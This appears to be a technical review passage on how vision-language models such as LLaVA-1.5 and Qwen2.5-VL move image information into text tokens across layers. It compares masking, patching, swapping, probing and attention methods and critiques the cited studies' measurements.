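- The one remaining image token still has content. The encoder mixes information between patches, so any token may hold a rough summary of the picture, and a rough summary is what Zhang and colleagues thought the first transfer carries. Merging into a token from another picture would be a stricter test.
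- GQA is one of the more forgiving benchmarks here. With the image missing from layers 1 to 7, the perception score on MME fell from 1507.6 to 1411.2. The paper lists this as a plain mask, but the GQA score beside it, 61.5, matches the merged version, so part of the MME loss probably remains even after merging.
- A harmless early mask shows only that later layers can supply the same information. In Wang and colleagues' sweep, access to the image in layers 1 to 8 alone raised LLaVA's GQA score by 9.2 points over no access. Layer 1 accounts for 5.8 of these, which might be the attention effect. The other 3.4 points are harder to explain that way.

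The early layers of LLaVA-1.5 probably do move some visual information, but not much, and the model can get it later.

### The middle layers

A band of layers can be necessary, sufficient or both. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Fan and colleagues tested necessity by blocking one band at a time:

| Layers without normal access to the image | GQA | TextVQA | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.0 | 58.2 | 1507.6 |
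| 1–7 | 61.5 | 56.8 | 1411.2 |
| 9–15 | 51.7 | 51.1 | 722.6 |
| 27–32 | 61.8 | 58.1 | 1488.5 |

Layers 9 to 15 matter far more than the other two bands, and they fall within the range of 7 to 15 that the two sweeps by Palacios and Wang and their colleagues pointed to. An attention artefact is unlikely, because blocking only the 10% of image tokens that received the most attention in these layers lowered the GQA score to 54.09, while blocking the 10% that received the least left it at 61.93.

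Still, the model keeps most of the image's benefit when this band is masked. Wang and colleagues measured 32.20 on GQA without the image, and their unmasked score was almost the same as that of Fan and colleagues. With 32.20 as the baseline, a score of 51.7 means the remaining 25 layers can supply about two thirds of what the image adds.

Kaduri and colleagues had tested a year earlier whether a limited band of layers is enough, using a much larger model, InternVL2-76B. They let the text read the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the network. The F1 score for the objects in the model's descriptions was between 0.75 and 0.81, depending on which positions they restricted, compared with a practical ceiling of about 0.8. The band is therefore enough for naming objects. The score ignores colours and other attributes, so a loss of that kind of detail could go unnoticed.

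Comparing a mask at one layer with a mask from that layer onward shows what the late layers contribute. With the image removed from layer 20 on, Fan and colleagues measured 59.13 on GQA, a drop of 2.82 points across thirteen layers. Wang and colleagues' score for the same cut was within 0.1 points of this. Skipping visual processing at layer 20 alone gave 61.66, a drop of 0.29, so layer 20 is clearly not decisive. These figures don't require the layers to be redundant, since thirteen drops of 0.29 would add up to 3.8 points, more than the measured 2.82.

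At layer 26 the order reverses, and the narrower intervention lowers the score more. Skipping that layer alone gave 61.40, while removing the image from there on gave 61.91. Fan and colleagues suggest that late visual information acts as noise. Alternatively, after the text state misses one step, layers 27 to 32 may process it worse when they can still read the image. Song and colleagues reported a dip at layer 29, which would mean that later layers can do harm if their mask covered one layer at a time. The onward sweep made that seem unlikely, but the layer 26 result is similar, in the same model and on the same benchmark. The effect is only half a point, though, so it would explain only a small dip.

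### Direct reading or relay through the question

Zhang and colleagues found that the last position read almost nothing directly from the image when answers were a word or phrase. Long descriptions were different in the experiments by Kaduri and colleagues described earlier, where F1 was 0.4 without direct reading and zero when the question tokens had no access to the image.

In the condition that produced the zero, the generated tokens could still read the whole image, but in the examples that Kaduri and colleagues print, the model refused to describe it or repeated "I'm sorry". The question tokens apparently carry some sign that an image is present, and without it the model never starts a description. The zero therefore doesn't measure how much information travels through the question. Starting the answer for the model with "The image shows" would test whether direct reading works once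 a description has begun.

Another of their experiments shows more clearly what the question tokens hold. They processed an image with the request "describe the image", kept only the stored vectors of that request, and then asked new yes/no questions from MME. Accuracy averaged 61%, compared with 50% for guessing and 85% for the full model. It was 73.5% on questions about the type of scene, but only 46.7% on counting and 46.7% on colour. Adding the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention raised the average to 81%. The tokens of a general request therefore seem to collect the gist of an image, while the details stay in the image tokens. The tokens of a question about colour would presumably collect the colour.

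Fan and colleagues blocked generated tokens from attending directly to the image during decoding, one band of layers at a time. On MM-Vet, a benchmark with longer answers, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 31.2 unmasked. The score fell to 28.3 when the stored image entries were removed from layers 9 to 15 (29.2 in the paper's more detailed breakdown) and to 26.1 when they were removed from every layer, but it rose to 33.8 when they were removed from layers 1 to 8. The GQA score never fell below 61.7, as expected with answers of a word or two. When generated tokens attend directly to the image, they too depend most on the middle layers.

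Newer models also seem to relay visual information through the prompt when answers are short, as in Osaka and colleagues' counting result with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, described earlier. Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, asked which part of the prompt relays it. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B short videos, sampled as 16 frames, with an instruction in Italian to choose the correct one of two descriptions. The descriptions differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or on a path. They counted the description whose words had the higher total log-probability as the model's choice.

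They blocked one region of the text at a time from reading the video, in all layers. Each task had 1,600 pairs. The last five columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Model and task | Accuracy without and with video | Instruction | Option A | Option B | Whole user text | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, spatial | 54%, 67% | +0.06 | −5.00 | −2.62 | −11.75 | −0.37 |
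| Qwen2.5-VL, causal | 62%, 81% | −0.81 | −7.87 | −4.87 | −15.50 | +0.25 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, spatial | 55%, 68% | −0.56 | −7.87 | −6.50 | −10.63 | −1.38 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, causal | 66%, 81% | −0.31 | −8.75 | −8.50 | −12.56 | +0.19 |

Blocking the whole user text removes 80–90% of what the video adds, while blocking the response removes little or nothing. Within the user text, only the options matter. This makes sense, because the options describe what to look for in the video, while the instruction is just "choose the correct description". However, the response repeats one of the options word for word, so generating it should require little further information from the video. The result may not hold for answers that the prompt doesn't contain.

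For Qwen, blocking the whole user text lowers performance by more than the sum of the drops from blocking each region separately, so the regions can partly substitute for one another. For LLaVA-OneVision, the combined drop is smaller than the sum. This is probably because blocking only one option biases the comparison, since the model can still check the other description against the video, and blocking both removes that bias.

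Option A also matters more than option B in every row, although Testa and colleagues assigned the correct description to the letters at random. Causal order could explain this. Option B comes second, so when its tokens can't attend to the video, they can still get information about it from option A's tokens, which have already attended to it. Option A's tokens can't get video information through option B because they come first.

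A finer version of the mask blocked image access for only certain words in the options. Blocking nouns consistently had one of the largest effects on the scores, and in LLaVA-OneVision the largest drops often came from blocking the words that distinguish the two options. The word groups differ in size, so blocking the same number of random words would show how much of the effect is due to the kind of word.

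On a third task, about the order of events, accuracy depended heavily on the scoring method. Qwen chose the right description in 43% of pairs when Testa and colleagues scored whole sentences, but in 77% when the model answered with a letter. For pairs with the word "while", accuracy under sentence scoring was 13% with the video and 12% without it. The model evidently prefers certain wordings, so we can learn little about vision from the knockouts on this task.

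Testa and colleagues applied each mask to all layers at once, then used the logit lens on that single run to get a value for each layer. From about layer 22 of 28, both models increasingly favour the correct description on the spatial and causal tasks. The study's layer curves show only where this preference becomes readable, and information from the video may have reached the options many layers earlier. Locating that step would require blocking only the options' access to the video and moving the mask through the layers, as an onward cut or a sliding window.

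## Checking the result with methods that do not remove tokens

A masked model may produce its answer through computations that the unmasked model doesn't use, and no mask avoids this problem completely. Other methods keep all the tokens and instead replace the image's content, compare two runs, or examine hidden states without changing them. These methods measure different things, so two of them can correctly identify different layers in the same model.

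### Swapping the image at one layer

Shi and colleagues ran the swapping experiment described earlier on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changing the picture at one layer and leaving the other 27 as they were. They then counted how often the output changed, with a different definition of "change" for each task:

| Task | What counts as a change | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The model says the object is absent, after a swap with a blank canvas | 0 to 10, with some effect almost everywhere |
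| Counting | The model gives a different number | 12 (87.4% of answers change) |
| Grounding (drawing a box around an object) | The new box matches the object's place in the other picture | 18 (100%) |
| Reading text | The model writes different text | 22 (92.8%) |

The grounding result is the most convincing because the model's box has to match the box for the other picture, with a shared area of more than half the area they cover together. In the counting and reading tasks, any changed answer scores, so a swap that only confuses the model does as well as one that transfers the other picture's content. Reporting how often the model gives the other picture's number or word would fix this.

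The location for counting also varies within the paper. The introduction gives layers 14 to 16, the results show a peak at layer 12, and a later experiment finds an effect on counting in layers 10 to 17 and 20 to 23. That is 12 of the 28 layers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that each function occupies two or three layers and the others contribute negligibly.

The later experiment gives some independent support for these twelve layers as a group, but not for a peak at any one of them. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on spatial questions using LoRA, which trains small additions to the existing weights. Accuracy on the counting part of CV-Bench rose from 68.0% to 72.6% when they trained only these layers, and to 69.0% when they trained only the others.

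Swapping and onward masking can give different results because swapping finds the layers with the most influence, while masking finds the last layer needed for the answer. If ten layers contribute equally, as in model A of the previous section, swapping one of them may never change the answer, so a low change rate doesn't mean that a layer is unused. The two methods agree fairly well for reading text, since removing the image from layer 21 onward also ruined the TextVQA score.

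Shi and colleagues describe the swap as part of decoding, but it changes one-token answers such as "3", so it probably affects at least the last prompt position. If it doesn't also affect the question tokens, the peaks show where the answer position gets information directly from the image, not where the question tokens do.

### Which source the answer follows

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* patches image tokens, question tokens and the last position separately. The question stays the same, but the replacement states come from a picture with a different answer. The restoration score measures how far patching moves the model towards that answer:

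$$\text{RS} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{other}} - p_{\text{original}}}$$

The three $p$ values are the probabilities of the other picture's answer in the patched run, a normal run on the original picture, and a normal run on the other picture. Suppose the model gives "green" a probability of 2% on the original picture, 92% on the other one, and 65% after patching. The score is then $(0.65-0.02)/(0.92-0.02) = 0.70$.

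The main tests use Qwen3-VL-4B. When the experiment replaced the question tokens' states at every layer, the image tokens still represented the original picture, so the two sources disagreed. These are the shares of answers that followed the image tokens:

| Task | Coloured shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | 100% | 96.7% |
| Relation between two objects | 2.0% | 8.6% |
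| Position of one object | 100% | 10.1% |

The model uses the information collected by the question tokens to identify relations, but it reads the image tokens directly for recognition. Which source it uses for position depends on the pictures, possibly because in a natural scene it first has to find the object among others.

Patching one layer at a time shows where the source changes. For relations, patching the image tokens stops affecting the answer in the middle layers, where patching the question tokens starts to affect it. This crossover is the closest counterpart to the start of a masking plateau. Recognition has no crossover, because patching the image tokens has a strong effect throughout the network and patching the question tokens has none.

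Knocking out the direct route in the same model had almost no effect on accuracy, even for recognition. To explain this, the study replaced the picture with random noise and set the question tokens' hidden states to those from a run with the real picture. The model then recognised the shape every time, and the object in a natural image 81.9% of the time. The question tokens therefore contain the object's identity, even though the model normally gets it from the image tokens. The study concludes that patching can identify a route that a model uses even when a knockout shows that the model can do without it.

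The same distinction applies to a masking sweep, so patching can show direct reading well after the plateau starts, and both results can be correct.

However, patching can miss a source's contribution, because it shows which source determines the answer when the two conflict, and in a normal run they agree. Suppose the image tokens add 10 nats in favour of the right answer and the question tokens add 3. If the question tokens are patched to favour the wrong answer by 3 nats instead, the right answer still leads by 7, and the wrong one has a probability of only about 0.1%. The restoration score is practically zero, although the question tokens supplied almost a quarter of the evidence in the normal run. Measuring the change in log-odds would reveal their share.

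The prompt can also change the route. Patching the question tokens had a substantial effect on recognition at several layers when the prompt listed the possible answers, but not when the question was open-ended. Rewording the prompt without changing the task or the answer format did not have this effect. A sweep on multiple-choice questions may therefore find a different route from the one the model uses to name an object without a list of options.

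### Early image tokens in later layers

To test whether the later layers do anything important to the image tokens themselves, Ghosh and colleagues combined image tokens from one layer with text tokens from a later one, as described earlier. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the captions kept nearly the same meaning (similarity close to 1.0) however far apart the two layers were. When they took the text tokens from the earlier layer instead, similarity fell steadily as the gap grew.

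Measures of the tokens' overall structure fit this result. One is the effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads:

$$r = \exp\!\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along direction $i$. If four directions have equal shares, $r$ is 4. For image tokens, the effective rank levels off after a short adjustment in the early layers, while text tokens keep reorganising. But rotating all the vectors together would leave $r$ unchanged, even though the next layer would compute different keys and values from them. A stable rank is therefore weak evidence that the content is stable. The substitution test is better evidence because it checks the output.

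The model may still use image tokens after they stop changing, because attention copies information out of a token without altering it. An image token that holds "yellow" at layer 5 can look the same at layer 20, even though a question token has copied that information at layer 12. Ghosh and colleagues likewise write that interchangeable doesn't mean redundant, and their captions got worse when they removed the image tokens.

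A substitution curve may be flat because early and late versions of the image tokens work equally well for the later layers, or because those layers do not read the tokens at all. Inserting early image tokens from a different picture would distinguish these cases. If the caption describes the new picture, the later layers are reading the tokens.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, ran a similar test on PaliGemma-3B, whose 18 layers are numbered 0 to 17. They asked the model how many objects were in a picture and copied hidden states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. The average KL divergence from the normal output was 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens. They take the small value as proof that image representations change little or not at all. This comparison has two problems.

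- At most three attention steps can still read the replaced image tokens, so the replacement has little chance to affect the output. The replaced text tokens include the position that produces the answer. The model therefore computes its answer almost directly from an early hidden state, which makes a huge divergence nearly inevitable.
- A divergence of 0.20 isn't negligible. In the earlier three-colour example, a divergence of 0.194 nats corresponded to a drop in the top answer's probability from 80% to 50%. Without a no-image run for comparison, there is no way to tell how much of the image's effect 0.20 represents.

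Copying the early image tokens into the middle layers gave a larger average divergence, 0.89. This result is more informative about the model because these layers have more opportunities to use the image. It suggests that early image tokens can't fully replace the normal ones there. All these averages come from samples of only 100 to 200 pictures.

Image tokens can also change a lot with little effect on the answer. *Attend, Transform, or Silence* (2026), a study of LLaVA and Qwen models, froze the image tokens' hidden states after layer 24 but let the text tokens keep attending to them. Performance fell only slightly, although the image tokens normally change substantially in those layers. So how much a token changes is a poor guide to how much the model uses it.

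### The distance between runs with and without the image

Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, run each question once with the image and once with text alone. At every layer, they compare the hidden states at the last position:

$$D_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \cos\!\left(z^{l,i}_{\text{with}},\, z^{l,i}_{\text{without}}\right)\right)$$

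They divide the questions into those whose answer changes when the image is missing and those whose answer stays the same. The "visual integration point" $l^*$ is the layer from which the distances in the two groups separate:

$$D_l(\text{changed}) - D_l(\text{same}) > \tau \quad \text{for every } l \ge l^*$$

Before $l^*$, the gap should be close to zero. Long and colleagues choose $\tau$ and $l^*$ by looking at each model's curves. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they place the separation at layers 18 to 20 on three datasets and use 18 in their calculations.

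The paper also gives an automatic rule, which divides the gap at each layer by its standard error and picks the first layer where the result is at least twice the average over all earlier layers. For Qwen, the rule gives layer 19. For Gemma-3-4B, it gives layer 16 instead of the 20 chosen by hand, and for InternVL3-8B, it gives 17 or 20, depending on the dataset, instead of 16. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the paper uses layer 9 in one place and reports about layer 12 in another. The location is therefore uncertain by several layers in some models. The rule can fail if the earlier gaps average below zero, because any small positive gap then passes.

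The integration point can disagree with masking because it is measured only at the last position. In the three-layer toy model, the question token copies "red" at layer 2, but the last position doesn't differ between the two runs until layer 3, so the distance does not detect the earlier transfer. The integration point also marks where a difference starts, whereas the masking curve reaches its plateau once the model no longer needs the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an integration point at layer 9 or 12 fits the onset of the POPE curve better than its plateau, which starts at about $k=16$.

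Grouping questions by whether their answers changed also guarantees some separation in late layers, because the model computes its answer from the last position's final state, and different answers require different states there. The integration point may therefore show when the last position starts to favour one answer rather than when visual information arrives. The "same" group also contains visual questions. On MME, 1,828 of 2,374 answers stayed the same, but these are yes/no questions, and a model without the image will often guess the answer it would have given with it.

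To test the grouping, Long and colleagues paired general-knowledge questions with unrelated photographs. Before the integration point, Qwen's distances were larger for these pairs than for real visual questions. So the early distance partly measures the presence of any image, useful or not. Comparing runs on two different pictures of the same size would avoid this problem. Also measuring the distance at the question tokens would show when they start to differ.

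### Internal distance compared with output divergence

Long and colleagues average the distance from $l^*$ to the last layer and call the result total visual integration. They tested how well it predicts whether an answer is correct, using two benchmarks designed to expose reliance on the language prior. The values are rank correlations, where 1 means that both measures order the questions identically:

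| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: VLind-Bench, ViLP | InternVL3-8B: VLind-Bench, ViLP |
|---|---|---|
| Total visual integration | 0.72, 0.63 | 0.67, 0.57 |
| Output divergence | 0.30, 0.51 | 0.16, 0.56 |
| Attention to the image | 0.09, −0.04 | 0.50, 0.07 |

They conclude that outputs don't show differences that are visible inside the model. Internal distance predicts correctness better than output divergence here, though only barely for InternVL3 on ViLP. The KL divergence is still suitable for a masking sweep, because the sweep measures how far a mask moves the output, and an image can move the output a long way towards a wrong answer.

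The questions may also favour Long and colleagues' measure. For VLind-Bench, they had a language model write yes/no questions whose correct answer is "yes". If the tested model says "no" without the image, its answer with the image is correct exactly when the image changes its answer. Any measure that is larger for changed answers will then predict correctness.

The correlations also do not confirm the location of the integration point, because they hardly change with the layer where averaging starts. For Gemma-3-4B on ViLP, the correlation is 0.7970 when averaging from layer 20 and 0.7973 when averaging from layer 16. The average is still useful for ranking questions.

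The size of the distance between the runs can also be misleading, because a large increase can come with only a small gain in accuracy. When Long and colleagues made Qwen pay more attention to the image, the average distance rose from 0.038 to 0.144, but accuracy rose only from 50.00% to 52.33%.

### Probes and reconstructed images

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the image from a hidden state. If it succeeds on new images, the hidden state contains information about that property, but the model may not be using it.

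In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B photographs of dogs, asked whether the image showed an animal, and trained a probe at each layer to identify the breed from the last position. The probe can identify the breed even though the model doesn't need it to answer "yes". A masking sweep on the same question couldn't show at which layer information about the breed reached that position, because losing it wouldn't change the answer.

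Yu and Lee then kept the probes fixed and changed the question. They infer four stages from where the probes fail:

| Layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Effect of changing the prompt | Stage they infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Little effect | Visual grounding |
| 5–11 | New wording lowers accuracy | Combining the image with the wording |
| 12–15 | Accuracy recovers when only the answer format differs ("1 or 0" for "yes or no") | Reasoning |
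| 16–32 | A new answer format lowers accuracy again | Formatting the answer |

Replacing "show" with "feature" lowered the probe's accuracy by about 40% at layer 13. The model may still have encoded the breed in a form that the old probe couldn't detect. Training a new probe on the new wording would test this. Qwen2-VL showed the same order of stages, with fewer layers for grounding and more for reasoning.

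Information can also be present when the model answers wrongly. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) found that probes could identify every tested feature of a diagram from a single hidden state in the vision encoder. These signals remained at the image positions in the language model, but at the text positions, signals for the existence and direction of the connecting lines appeared only in intermediate layers. Probing the image positions alone would suggest that the information was available throughout.

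A probe can even find something that the picture doesn't show. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) trained probes to predict an object's typical colour from greyscale photographs, and they succeeded in the decoder layers of the models tested. With blank images, accuracy was close to that of always guessing the most common class, which rules out the text as the source. The colour must therefore have come from an association with the object, so a probe for "yellow" may be detecting that the object is a banana.

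*When Vision Becomes Text* (2026) measured how much of the variation among image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B lies in the directions that text tokens occupy. The share grows with depth, which the paper describes as visual information being integrated into the text space. But image tokens can come to resemble text tokens without passing any information to them, so this isn't evidence of transfer.

Reconstructing a picture from hidden states adds the risk that the decoder may fill in missing details. In *Do You Remember?* (2026), reconstructions from a language model's image positions showed a blurred face, neck and skin tone. The paper first treated these as preserved visual structure, but a control experiment showed that they came from what the decoder had learned about pictures in general. Running the decoder on states from a different picture is a simple way to check for this.

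The type of decoder also matters. *SCALER* (2026) reconstructed visual features from several depths of a 28-layer model. When the decoder was a small transformer, a judge model rated almost all reconstructions from layer 10 and deeper as related to the original image. A simpler network did much worse on the same hidden states, so a poor reconstruction may reflect a weak decoder. The test used only 60 images, and "related" is a lenient criterion.

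Probes and masks can disagree. If a probe finds a property in late layers where masking is harmless, the information is still there but the answer no longer depends on it. If masking hurts performance at a layer where a probe finds nothing, the information may be in a form the probe can't detect, or the mask may have caused other damage.

### Attention to the image

In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) show how looking for integration where the text pays most attention to the image can mislead, even though attention weights are easy to record in a normal run. The first author also led the study of cross-attention models mentioned earlier. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which takes video and sound, on multiple-choice questions about people speaking in videos.

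Through most of the model's 36 layers, the last position attends mainly to text. At layer 31, counted from zero, its attention to the video jumps, and it stays high to the end. Most of the extra attention goes to a few attention sinks, usually the first token of a video frame, so the jump may not mean that the model is taking in visual information again. The hidden states of these sinks have very large values in the same dimensions as those of the sinks in the system prompt.

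Suharitdamrong and colleagues then blocked access from layer 31 to the last layer:

| Mask in layers 31–35 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 42.24% |
| Video hidden from the last position | 42.24% |
| Video hidden from all text | 42.31% |
| Video and sound hidden from all text | 42.52% |

The jump in attention has no visible effect on accuracy. Accuracy could have fallen a long way, since guessing would score 25%, but the test doesn't show whether the answer probabilities changed. It also covers only one-token answers, so reading text or writing a description might still depend on these layers.

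Per-token averages can mislead in the opposite direction. Shanbhag and colleagues report that PaliGemma's last position gives an average text token about 0.005 of its attention and an average image token less than 0.001 in most layers, and conclude that the model relies on text. But they count 1,024 image tokens, which at 0.0005 each would together receive about half of all the attention. At the reported peak of 0.0013 each, they would receive 133%, which is impossible, so the token count or the averages must be wrong. It is safer to report the total for the whole image and show the attention sinks separately.

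### The layers found in Qwen2.5-VL-7B

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the most results from different methods. Several of them, including the POPE plateau, the integration point and the grounding peak, fall near layers 18 to 20. These results are compatible, since the question tokens could collect most of the information needed to answer a yes/no question by about layer 18, where the last position starts to favour an answer. But the tasks and the measured events differ, so the results don't confirm a single integration layer.

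Comparing methods on the same questions would be a stronger test. If masking the image tokens from layer $k$ on doesn't change the answer, the text positions must already hold enough information to produce it by then. Copying their hidden states into a run on a noise image, and masking that image's tokens from layer $k$ on, should then restore the answer. If it doesn't, the code or the layer numbering is probably wrong.

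In the table, $k$ is the first layer without the image. The other layer numbers are the ones used in the papers, and Shi and colleagues appear to count layers from zero.

| Method | Task | Layers found | Sense of integration measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the image from layer k on (Wang and colleagues) | POPE | 95% of the benefit from k = 19 | End of the transfer that the answer needs |
| The same | GQA | 95% of the benefit from k = 25 | The same |
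| The same (Shi and colleagues) | TextVQA | Still incomplete at k = 25 | The same |
| Swapping the image at one layer (Shi and colleagues) | Recognition | 0–10, weaker effect almost everywhere | Where one layer's image content can change the answer |
| The same | Counting | Peak at 12, some effect at 10–17 and 20–23 | The same |
| The same | Grounding | Peak at 18 | The same |
| The same | Reading text | Peak at 22 | The same |
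| Early image tokens in later layers (Ghosh and colleagues) | Captions | No layer stands out | Whether further processing of the image tokens matters |
| Distance between runs with and without the image (Long and colleagues) | Yes/no and multiple-choice questions | 18–20 | Where the last position starts to reflect a changed answer |
| Logit lens (Testa and colleagues) | Choosing a description of a video | From about 22 | Where the preferred answer becomes readable |
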